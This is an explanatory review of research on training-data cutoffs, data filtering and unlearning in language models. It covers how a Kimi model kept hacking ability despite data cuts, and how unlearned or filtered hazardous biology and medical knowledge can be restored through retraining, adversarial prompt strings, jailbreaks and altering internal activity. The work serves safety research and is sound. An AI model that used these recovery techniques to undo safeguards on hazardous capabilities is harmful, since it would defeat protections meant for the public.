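The test is reliable only if the training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM and tests it and similar models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One test measures how well a model predicts a short description of each event, and in another the model answers questions about the events. Descriptions became harder to predict around each model's cutoff date and stayed harder afterwards, as expected if the training data mostly excluded later material. The difficulty began to rise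 shortly before the cutoff, perhaps because people had not yet written much about the most recent years.

Right answers about earlier events can also be misleading. As *A Language Model from 1913* points out, a model might know about an 1850 event from a modern account that slipped into its training data. The same problem would affect a test of discovery. If a model with a 1913 cutoff produced a later theory, researchers would have to rule out that it had read about the theory in a modern preface or a misdated book.

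*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, shows that missing knowledge is also hard to measure. Its researchers tested how well the model predicted each year's entries in year-by-year histories compiled after 1840. The model predicted later years less well, but so did models of older text that had no 1840 cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text itself. Some of the decline must therefore come from something other than missing knowledge, such as changes in wording or subject matter. A developer who saw a filtered model predict text about a withheld domain poorly could likewise overestimate how much the filter had removed.

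These checks measure how well a training cutoff keeps out later information. They do not measure whether a model can reach later discoveries by reasoning, or learn a later skill such as programming from a few examples. Failing to recall later events does not show whether a model has either ability, because it could not work out who won an election in 1960 however well it reasoned.

A test of discovery would have to consider what evidence existed before the model's training cutoff. By 1913, physicists had special relativity, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. A very good reasoner might have used text alone to reach general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The discoverers of DNA's structure, by contrast, relied in 1953 on X-ray images and chemical measurements that nobody had made in 1913, so a model with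 a 1913 cutoff could at best have listed the structure among many possibilities.

Teaching such a model to program would measure sample efficiency more directly. Researchers would show it more and more short programs with explanations, and record how many it needed before it could write a correct new one. That number would be n, the amount of data the learner needs, for a domain with almost no leaks. But the result would be hard to apply to current commercial models. A model trained only on old books has much less text to learn from than they do, so it might fail because it is generally weak rather than because it has never seen a program.

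### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro could still hack

After the cuts to its later training data described earlier, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent without the cuts and 33.3 percent for its predecessor, K3. The model may have worked out the missing knowledge from ordinary programming material, but there are other possible explanations.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article on Moonshot's announcement, that the company had not set out to teach hacking but noticed the model getting steadily better at it as the later stages of training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text and practice tasks, which it then removed. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short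 hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

Allowing three attempts per task makes the effect of the cuts look smaller. If every task were equally difficult and every attempt independent, a score of 90.5 percent would mean a 54 percent chance of success per attempt, and a score of 81 percent would mean about 43 percent. The cuts would then have reduced that chance by about a fifth. This is only a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty, but a single-attempt score might have shown a larger loss.

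Part of the remaining ability probably comes from skills used in ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how data moves through it and notice where the programmer made a mistake. A model that fixes bugs practises all of this. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so it required less specialist knowledge than finding an unknown flaw in a program without its source.

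However, better programming alone doesn't fit the figures well. On Moonshot AI's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose about 5 points, from 55.95 percent for K3 to 61.2 percent for K3.1 Pro, while the released model's hacking score rose by almost 48 points. Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, and a small improvement in skill can raise a score sharply if many tasks were just out of reach. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that something besides coding skill improved.

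Another likely cause is knowledge from K3's pretraining, which the announced cuts did not cover. The later training may mostly have taught the model to use that knowledge over many steps without losing track. Some security text could also have slipped past the filter in the later stages, but Moonshot did not give the filter's miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

General reasoning ability may have contributed as well. K3.1 Pro had much more practice than K3 at long tasks in hundreds of fields, where it learned to form a guess, test it and try something else if the guess was wrong. This kind of persistence is useful in hacking because the model can run the program and see at once whether an attack worked.

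The most plausible explanation combines all of these, with the model building on knowledge left over from K3 and general training producing most of the improvement. K3 could still have known a great deal about computer security even though the UK and US government AI institutes had found it significantly worse than the best models at hacking, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

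The case is therefore weak evidence that models can infer a domain nobody has taught them. It is better evidence that a developer cannot remove a skill by cutting its most obvious material late in training while general ability keeps improving. To separate the explanations, Moonshot could train a smaller model from scratch with security material removed at every stage. If that model still hacked well, the main causes would be overlap and reasoning rather than leftover knowledge. It would also help to know which tasks the released model lost. If most of them need particular attack techniques, that would suggest the filter had removed specialist knowledge but left general skill untouched.

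### What a model can and cannot infer

People have long inferred missing knowledge from related facts. In 1871, the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the density and atomic weight of an undiscovered element from its neighbours in the periodic table. Gallium, discovered four years later, closely matched his predictions. Mendeleev could infer these properties because they follow a pattern, but he could not have inferred an arbitrary fact such as the element's name.

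Treutlein and colleagues draw a similar distinction to explain one of their results. Earlier studies had found that a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer the reverse question about B. But the models Treutlein's team trained could run a hidden function backwards after seeing it run only forwards. The researchers suggest that a simple function has a structure the model can exploit, while a relationship between two new names is arbitrary.

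A sufficiently capable model could infer the following from permitted text:

- **Regularities.** A pattern that runs through many permitted examples can reveal a missing case. Greater sample efficiency matters most here, because it reduces the number of examples a model needs to find the pattern.
- **Consequences of known principles.** A model can derive these if it reasons reliably over enough steps. Better reasoning and quick ways to check each step help more than greater sample efficiency does.
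- **Skills made up of permitted skills.** Much of hacking falls into this group. A model that learns faster from practice will need fewer exercises to combine the parts.

It could not infer these from text alone, however efficiently it learned:

- **Arbitrary particulars.** Names, dates, passwords and a designer's free choices do not follow from anything else, so the information has to leak or come from someone who knows it.
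- **Unpublished measurements that theory cannot predict.** A model can narrow the range of likely values, but someone has to do the experiment. A more efficient learner would need fewer experiments.
- **Tacit skill.** Practical know-how that nobody has written down, discussed earlier, has to come from demonstrations or practice.

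## What fast relearning after unlearning shows

Some models seem to learn a dangerous subject from very few examples. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 64.4 percent. Unlearning cut this to 29.9 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on just five examples then raised it to 62.4 percent. People who expect data restrictions to fail often cite results like this one. If five examples could teach a model a withheld subject, almost any leak of the withheld data would be enough to defeat the restriction.

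But the five examples came from text that the researchers wanted the model to keep, not from the removed material. The test has nearly 1,300 questions, so the model gained about 400 right answers, far more than five examples can contain. Most of that knowledge must have stayed in the weights after unlearning. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could learn the material as quickly if it had never been trained on it.

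### How unlearning can hide knowledge

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three common methods. Gradient difference trains the model to minimise its loss on the retain set minus its loss on the forget set, so that its predictions get worse only on the forget set. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens when it reads text from the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that its internal activity in certain layers moves towards a random direction when it reads text from the forget set, but stays almost unchanged for other text.

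None of these methods checks whether the knowledge has been removed from the weights, and a small change to the weights can be enough to make the output wrong. Suppose the lower layers of a network retrieve a fact and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Unlearning can then stop the model from answering correctly by disrupting only the upper layers. Retraining on a few answers of the same kind may repair those layers and make many other facts available again at once.

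Measurements inside models support this. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after one round of unlearning. It was nearly the same in every layer, although the model had become less accurate on the removed text. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned a whole category of pictures, and found that those pictures still formed a cluster inside the network. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few of them mostly failed to restore the category, but rebuilding the missing output from their average internal activity did restore it, sometimes with a single picture. A failed attempt at relearning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

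### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which retraining should not be able to teach the model the answers. They count a fact F as erased from a model M if the mutual information I(M; F) is 0. In their example, if unlearning had erased the year the World Health Organization was founded (1948), the weights would contain no information about whether it was 1948 or 1949.

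The test used Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and worked as follows:

1. Deeb and Roger chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five groups of 157.
2. They applied unlearning to all five groups.
3. They fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

They then calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, this rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method they tried, as long as unlearning had done little harm to the model's other abilities. One method, RMU, left hidden knowledge about the dates of events even when it did severe harm. After RMU had cut accuracy on other questions to 25 percent, the model could still recover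 much of what it had known about those dates.

Two checks with invented birthdays show that the test can distinguish hidden facts from missing ones. In the first, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the upper half, so that the facts would remain in the model. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83 percent on the others. In the second, they gave the same retraining to a model that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones, close to guessing.

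The second check is a never-trained control, a model that was not originally trained on the data but gets the same retraining. Here it rules out the possibility that learning some birthdays helps a model guess the others. But it covers only the birthdays. An equivalent control for historical dates or hazardous biology would need a model pretrained without them, which is expensive.

The birthday experiments also showed that unlearning can erase facts. When the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35 percent, so accuracy must also have been below 35 percent, little better than the control's. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. Studies that use invented facts may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove dangerous knowledge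 learned in pretraining.

The test would wrongly suggest erasure if a model still stored the facts but kept each one in a different place, because retraining on some would not recover the others. The test also can't be used for skills such as programming, because practice on one part of a skill helps with the rest.

### How closely the retraining text must match

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also tried to separate relearning from new learning. They point out that an earlier study had retrained a model on three Harry Potter books and then asked questions that those books answer, so they removed the answers from their own retraining text. In one experiment, a model that had unlearned Harry Potter material could no longer name the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After they retrained it on passages that never mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger",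 it gave her full name again.

In another experiment, the model unlearned facts about invented authors and was then retrained on text that left out certain book titles. In both experiments, the model recovered the missing name or title in more than 70 percent of tests after brief unlearning, but less often after more extensive unlearning. With the invented authors, recovery declined after about 40 steps of retraining, perhaps because the new text had begun to overwrite what was left of the original facts.

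Hu and colleagues also retrained models on general paragraphs based on public articles related to hazardous questions, and checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer the test questions. In one example, another model scored the answer 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards and 8 again after retraining. However, the score measured the answer's relevance, so a fluent answer on the right subject could score well without containing accurate hazardous knowledge.

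Doshi and Stickland (2024) report in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods, one of them RMU. They also found that, in some cases, rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold without any retraining.

Xu and colleagues put Yi-6B, an open-weight model, through 100 successive rounds of unlearning on scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9 percent to zero. They then compared retraining the model on the removed text, on text it was supposed to retain, and on unrelated text.

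| Retraining text, as a share of the removed text | Accuracy after retraining on removed text | Accuracy after retraining on retained text | Accuracy after retraining on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a small amount of the removed text restored far more accuracy than training on the same amount of any other text, but enough unrelated text also restored most of the lost accuracy. Paraphrased questions, a jailbreak and five examples in the prompt all failed on this model. This result probably differs from Doshi and Stickland's because 100 rounds of unlearning had disrupted the model too badly for any prompt to work. A developer who tested it only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

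These figures probably overstate how much specific knowledge survived. Repeated unlearning had damaged the model generally. In a run with slightly gentler settings, accuracy on retained text fell from 65.5 to 6.2 percent. Abstracts and code also contain a lot of ordinary language and standard phrasing, which a model can predict without having been trained on those documents. So some of the recovery must have been the return of general ability. Xu and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never been trained on the removed text, so their figures can't show how much.

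Retraining on the removed text can also teach the model something new. In some of Xu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on that text rose to 83.8 percent, above the original 78.9. They suggest unlearning and relearning together may improve the model's internal organisation. A simpler explanation is that they retrained the model on the same text they used to test it.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

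*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly unlearned models regained knowledge and compared them with a control that had never been trained on it. The experiment used a one-billion-parameter language model and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The control had trained on 90 percent of the authors, while the unlearned models had trained on all of them and then unlearned the other 10 percent. Every model then trained on the full set, including the removed answers.

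They tested RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO) and their own pruning method. NPO penalises the model for agreeing with the forget set, and the pruning method sets selected weights to zero. The score is the largest share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the beginning, so a score of 0.75 means that it needs the first quarter.

| Passes over the retraining data | Never-trained control | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
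|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

With enough retraining, the models recovered the knowledge regardless of which unlearning method had been used. But the control also improved, because the retraining data contained the answers. It gained 0.305 after ten passes by learning those answers for the first time. The pruned model gained 0.690, so new learning could account for as much as 44 percent of its improvement. After one pass, the control had gained only 0.008 and the RMU model 0.426, so almost all of the RMU model's early recovery came from knowledge it already had.

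The control needed ten passes to reach 0.365. The RMU model exceeded that score after one, the NPO model between three and five, and the pruned model between five and ten. All four had the same network design and received the same data under the same training settings. The large differences in speed therefore come from what each unlearning method left in the weights, not from the learning procedure's sample efficiency.

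A filtered model needs n tokens to learn the withheld domain, while an unlearned model needs a smaller number, m. If n is 100 million and m is one million, the hundredfold difference measures how much knowledge unlearning left behind. If a better learning procedure cut n to 10 million, the safety margin from withholding data would shrink to a tenth of its size. But we can't tell what n is, or whether it is falling, from an experiment that measures only m. A low m is a reason to distrust unlearning as a safeguard, even if sample efficiency never improves again.

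The number of examples needed for relearning also depends on the training settings. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, raised the RMU model's score after one pass from 0.047 to 0.461. Simpler training algorithms recovered almost nothing from any model. Deeb and Roger likewise found that a method designed to make fine-tuning harder failed once they tried enough settings. Slow relearning may therefore result only from poor settings. Unlearning could also damage a model so badly that it learns everything more slowly. The pruned model, for example, scored 0.405 on a measure of general usefulness, against 0.593 for the never-trained control.

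The control's results are more relevant to sample efficiency. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues repeated the one-pass test with a 3-billion-parameter model and with different shares of the authors removed. On average, the never-trained control gained 0.019 with the larger model and 0.007 with the smaller one. This fits the earlier evidence that larger models learn more from the same text, although the gains are tiny and each comes from a single run. The larger model's gain is also far below the 0.700 gained by the RMU model of the same size. To test whether data restrictions are weakening, researchers would need many such controls, trained with older and newer learning procedures on increasing amounts of withheld material.

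### When the test itself teaches

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of unlearning are inconclusive because they give the model new information. They turned TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of them. Accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have been recovering hidden knowledge. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option.

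If the same thing happened to an unlearned model, a researcher could mistake these patterns for returning knowledge. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using random birthdays. The control in *Distance Is Not Enough* also helps, because it had already trained on most of the authors and would have learned many of the shared patterns before the test began.

Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by giving the highest probability to the right letter or to the full text of the right answer. Feng and colleagues found that retraining on retained data tended to restore the original accuracy on hazardous biology when they scored models by the letter, but often didn't when they scored them by the text, especially after NPO. The recovery from five examples therefore doesn't show that a model has regained everything it could once do with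 the knowledge, because it may recognise the right answer among four without being able to produce it.

Prompts could in theory carry answers as well. In one kind of test, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes the unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold at most about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the answers it elicited. But the search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so it is hard to see how the string could contain hundreds of other answers.

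But Feng and colleagues have some direct evidence for their concern. They overtrained a copy of a small model on the test questions and searched for a string that worked on that copy. Adding the string to the original model's prompts raised its accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have carried some answers or just helped the model handle the question format.

The criticism weakens claims about how much hidden knowledge a particular test reveals, but it doesn't make fast relearning better evidence of high sample efficiency. A model can score higher by picking up shared patterns or learning to handle a question format, without learning the withheld domain.

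### Two models that give the same answers

Lee and colleagues compared models that behaved almost identically but had been trained on different data. They trained one small model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the two gave almost the same output. This was perfect unlearning by the usual standard, because the bilingual model now behaved as if it had never seen Korean.

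They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. When they then trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. All three had behaved alike before this training, so the formerly bilingual model's head start must have come from traces of Korean that remained in its weights.

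The result was the same when the researchers used addition and subtraction as the permitted skills and multiplication and division as the withheld ones. The control could already add and subtract, but it learned to multiply and divide much more slowly than a model that had once known how. In this case, related skills helped much less than hidden knowledge of the skill itself, which counts against the argument that knowing neighbouring subjects puts a filtered model in much the same position as an unlearned one.

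Results from the third model also suggested a way to make unlearning last. Distillation trains one model on another's output. If the first model retains knowledge of a subject but little of it appears in the output, the new model has little to learn it from. Lee and colleagues applied each of the three unlearning methods to a model, then distilled the result into a new model that started with random weights. The new models relearned the removed material much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

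A distilled model can learn only from the first model's behavior, so it also inherits any mistakes in unlearning. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU had 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 percent and 1.3 percent for the model unlearned with maximum entropy. The model distilled after RMU was correspondingly less resistant to relearning than the one distilled after maximum entropy, but more resistant than a model without distillation.

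Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβR

where θ stands for a model's weights, R is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Raising α made relearning slower but required more computation for the repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data, which makes the method attractive where labelling a whole corpus is impractical.

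The results were weaker on a more realistic task, in which Lee and colleagues used the method to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on average on a test of general knowledge, and some competing methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

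If distillation does remove the hidden knowledge, an attacker would have to teach the new model the subject almost from the beginning, as with a filtered model. Sample efficiency would then matter again, because a better learning procedure would need fewer examples.

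## How much new data restores a capability that was filtered out

A model that never trained on a subject has little hidden knowledge of it to recover, so retraining such a model is the most direct way to measure how many examples a model needs to learn the subject. Researchers train one model on filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. They then train the filtered model on more and more text about the withheld subject and count the tokens until it reaches a chosen performance target.

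In published tests, some filtered models reached their target after training on about 100,000 tokens, roughly ten research papers, while others had still not reached theirs after 300 million. Most of this difference probably comes from the choice of target.

### Expert questions after 300 million tokens

The larger figure comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter of its two filters removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage rich in scientific text. *Deep Ignorance* then retrained the models on 24,453 documents about topics related to biological threats. Each model went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps.

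The target capability was answering expert questions, which is hard to test fairly. On the biology part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

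The filtered models resisted this retraining up to the last step. The comparison models were trained on all the data and then put through circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. They resisted the retraining for less than a tenth as long. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking quickly but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had never learned most of the harmful knowledge.

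Other kinds of attack did restore some of the lost performance. When the researchers directly altered the filtered models' internal activity, scores rose on the multiple-choice test but not on the version that didn't show the options. They suspect the models had learned a trick for choosing among options rather than any biology. Every defence they tried failed when they both retrained a model and put a passage containing the answer in its prompt.

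*Deep Ignorance* tested retraining on at most 305 million tokens, so the amount that would fully restore the missing knowledge is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues treat that figure as the amount needed for recovery and estimate that the computation would cost less than $100, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models withstood a retraining run of that size. Its researchers agree that computation is a weak barrier, since anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

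A more sample-efficient learner would weaken this barrier. A human specialist who had read 24,000 papers on a subject twice could probably answer most of the questions they covered. Models of this size often have to be trained on a fact many times before they can recall it, so two passes may have been too few. A learner that remembered most facts after training on them once or twice might pass the same test with the same documents, or with far fewer.

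The models were also weak to begin with. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology test, only about 4 points above the score from always picking the longest answer. A stronger model would have more background knowledge to help it understand new papers.

### Medical papers after 100,000 tokens

Rathi and Radford, and separately Glarou and Jaggi, used a different target. Both teams filtered medicine out of a collection of educational web pages, then retrained the filtered models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They measured how much retraining a filtered model needed to predict other PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they looked for the training settings that reached this point soonest, so that they would not mistake the effect of poor settings for resistance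 to relearning medicine.

Rathi and Radford compared several kinds of filtering with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model filtered by document needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to regain the capability. A model that had medical words in its training text but was not trained to predict them needed 3 times as many, and one whose training text had placeholders instead of medical words needed 13 times as many. By this measure, the choice of filter mattered more than the choice between unlearning and document filtering. The last model probably needed the most tokens because it had to learn what medical words mean almost from nothing, while the others had seen many of them in context.

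Glarou and Jaggi published the absolute numbers for their own models. Their strict document filter removed 20 percent of the text and caught 99 percent of the medical documents in a test set. The filtered models still matched the unfiltered ones after very little retraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
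| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.0058% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0027% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 0.0012% |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.00049% |

The shares are based on a training recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model has 113 million parameters, so its training data comes to about 2.26 billion tokens, and 0.13 million tokens is 0.0058 percent of that total.

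One comparison in this study is close to a direct test of whether better learning procedures reduce the data needed. Glarou and Jaggi also trained and retrained the two smallest models with an older training algorithm. The filtered models then needed 0.27 million and 0.19 million tokens to catch up, compared with 0.13 million and 0.12 million with the newer algorithm. The comparison is rough because the older algorithm's figures come from single runs, and the unfiltered models that set the target were also trained with that algorithm. Still, it suggests that changing the algorithm alone can cut the data needed by a third or more.

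### Why the target matters so much

Predicting the text of a medical paper is much easier than answering medical questions. Most of the words are ordinary English, statistics, or stock phrases, so a model can greatly improve its average prediction by learning how such papers are written.

The filtered models were also fairly close to the unfiltered ones on this measure. At 521 million parameters, filtering by document raised the loss on PubMed articles by 0.23, which means the filtered model gave the right next token about 20 percent less probability, on average, than the unfiltered model did. On the correct answers to medical questions, the gap was 1.37, which means the filtered model assigned about a quarter as much probability as the unfiltered model.

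Glarou and Jaggi checked whether closing the gap on papers also closed the gap on medical answers. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical answers before retraining and again when it matched its unfiltered counterpart on papers. The figures below show how much higher that loss was than the unfiltered model's. They come from the final version of each model, so they differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

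| Model size (parameters) | Added loss on medical answers before retraining | Added loss after matching on papers |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

Retraining did not narrow the gap in answering questions. The models did slightly worse afterwards, but this may only reflect a shift towards the style of journal articles, since they also became a little worse at questions on other subjects.

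The comparison also favours the filtered model because only that model was retrained on journal articles, while the unfiltered model had trained mainly on web pages. The filtered model could therefore make up for missing medical knowledge by having learned more about how papers are written. A stricter test would retrain both models in the same way and measure the remaining gap.

The medical text that leaked through the filter supports the same conclusion. The classifier's results on test documents imply that about 9 percent of the corpus was medical and that the filter missed about 1 percent of that medical text. If the same proportions hold for tokens, the largest filtered model had already trained on roughly 20 million tokens of leaked medical text and was still behind. It then caught up after training on only 0.1 million tokens of journal articles, which are unlikely to have taught it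 much medicine that the 20 million had not.

The results of 0.1 million and more than 300 million tokens are compatible. The smaller number shows how quickly a model adapts to a type of text, and the larger one shows that even a great deal of text may not give a model expert knowledge. The studies also differ in model size, subject and filter, so we cannot attribute the whole 3,000-fold difference to what the models were relearning.

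Average prediction sometimes takes more retraining to restore than a practical ability does. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein models. Their largest model regained its ability to rank mutations in viral proteins after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of retraining (one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), but it took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. A developer who measured only prediction loss would have overestimated how much retraining was needed to restore the more practical ability.

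### What happens as models grow

The share of pretraining in Glarou and Jaggi's table falls about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest. Rathi and Radford found a similar fall for every method they tested, and it was fastest after unlearning. These results do not necessarily show that larger models learn a missing subject from far fewer examples.

Most of the fall, however, comes from the larger amount of training text. The largest model in the table trained on 9.1 times as much text as the smallest, so its share would have fallen by a factor of 9.1 even if both had needed the same number of tokens. Only the remaining factor of 1.3 reflects a smaller requirement. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers checked progress only about every 41,000 tokens, which is more than the difference between 0.13 million and 0.10 million.

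The absolute number of tokens matters for someone retraining a released model, because they have to collect them, and that number hardly changed. Leaks through the filter grow with the corpus unless the miss rate falls, so the safety margin against them shrinks in line with the share, twelvefold in this case. The size of that margin can't be calculated from these figures, because the leaked web pages evidently helped the models predict journal articles much less than the same number of tokens from such articles did.

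The target rises with model size, so the amount of new data needed would fall faster if the target were fixed. For example, Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model already predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, so it needed no retraining to match that smaller model.

Larger protein models instead needed a larger share, partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share did not automatically fall as models grew. They had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. Larger models did improve faster with each step of retraining, but filtering had left them so much further behind their unfiltered counterparts that they still needed more tokens.

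The reported computation corresponds to about 0.3 billion tokens for the model with 150 million parameters, about 1 billion for the one with 650 million, and 0.8 billion to 1.3 billion for the one with 3 billion. The requirement clearly rose between the first two sizes but may have levelled off after that. Even for the largest model, the computation cost less than $80.

Roland and colleagues retrained filtered language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on a fixed sample of about half a million tokens from each withheld subject, then measured how far each model recovered. The larger models stayed further behind their unfiltered counterparts. At 20 tokens per parameter, however, half a million tokens is 0.05 percent of the smallest model's pretraining data and only 0.0005 percent of the largest's. The result shows that one small sample does less to close a larger gap, but not how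 many tokens would close it.

The protein study also found that some ability can return without withheld data. Maiwald and colleagues retrained a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average score for ranking mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On other viral proteins unrelated to the retraining data, the retraining closed 33 percent of the gap. It improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered model still scored lower. But for someone with a fixed goal, the filtered model's own score would matter more than how it compares with the unfiltered model's. Training on Wikipedia articles had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because they have much less in common with specialist virology than non-viral proteins have with viral ones.

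### What unlearning adds to a filtered model

The two medical studies' results on unlearning appear to conflict. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the unlearned model needed fewer tokens to recover than any filtered model. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, models unlearned with RMU needed 34 to 47 percent more tokens than filtered models.

The results differ because the teams applied unlearning to different models. Rathi and Radford used it as an alternative to filtering, so their model still had medical knowledge from pretraining that retraining could revive. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, and found that it adds a little resistance to retraining when most of the knowledge is already missing.

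Most of that added resistance was superficial. At 521 million parameters, RMU raised the added loss on medical answers from 1.37 to 5.35, which made the model appear to have much less medical knowledge than the filtered one. By the time the RMU model could match the unfiltered model on papers, its added loss on medical answers had dropped to 1.63, close to the filtered model's 1.54. *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar result for adding circuit breaking to filtering, which improved resistance to attacks through prompts and internal activity but improved resistance to retraining slightly at most.

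### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi had more success when they suppressed medical knowledge during the model's initial training. Their method, described earlier, adds occasional training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many PubMed tokens the suppressed models needed to match the unfiltered ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after suppression | Compared with filtering alone | Share of pretraining |
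|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 3 times | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 4 times | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 1.58 million | 14 times | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 2.09 million | 20 times | 0.010% |

With this method, the amount of new data needed to restore the capability clearly rose with model size, increasing more than fivefold over the whole range, although it still gradually fell as a share of pretraining. If a developer used this method, outsiders would therefore need more data to restore the capability in larger models, at least up to a billion parameters.

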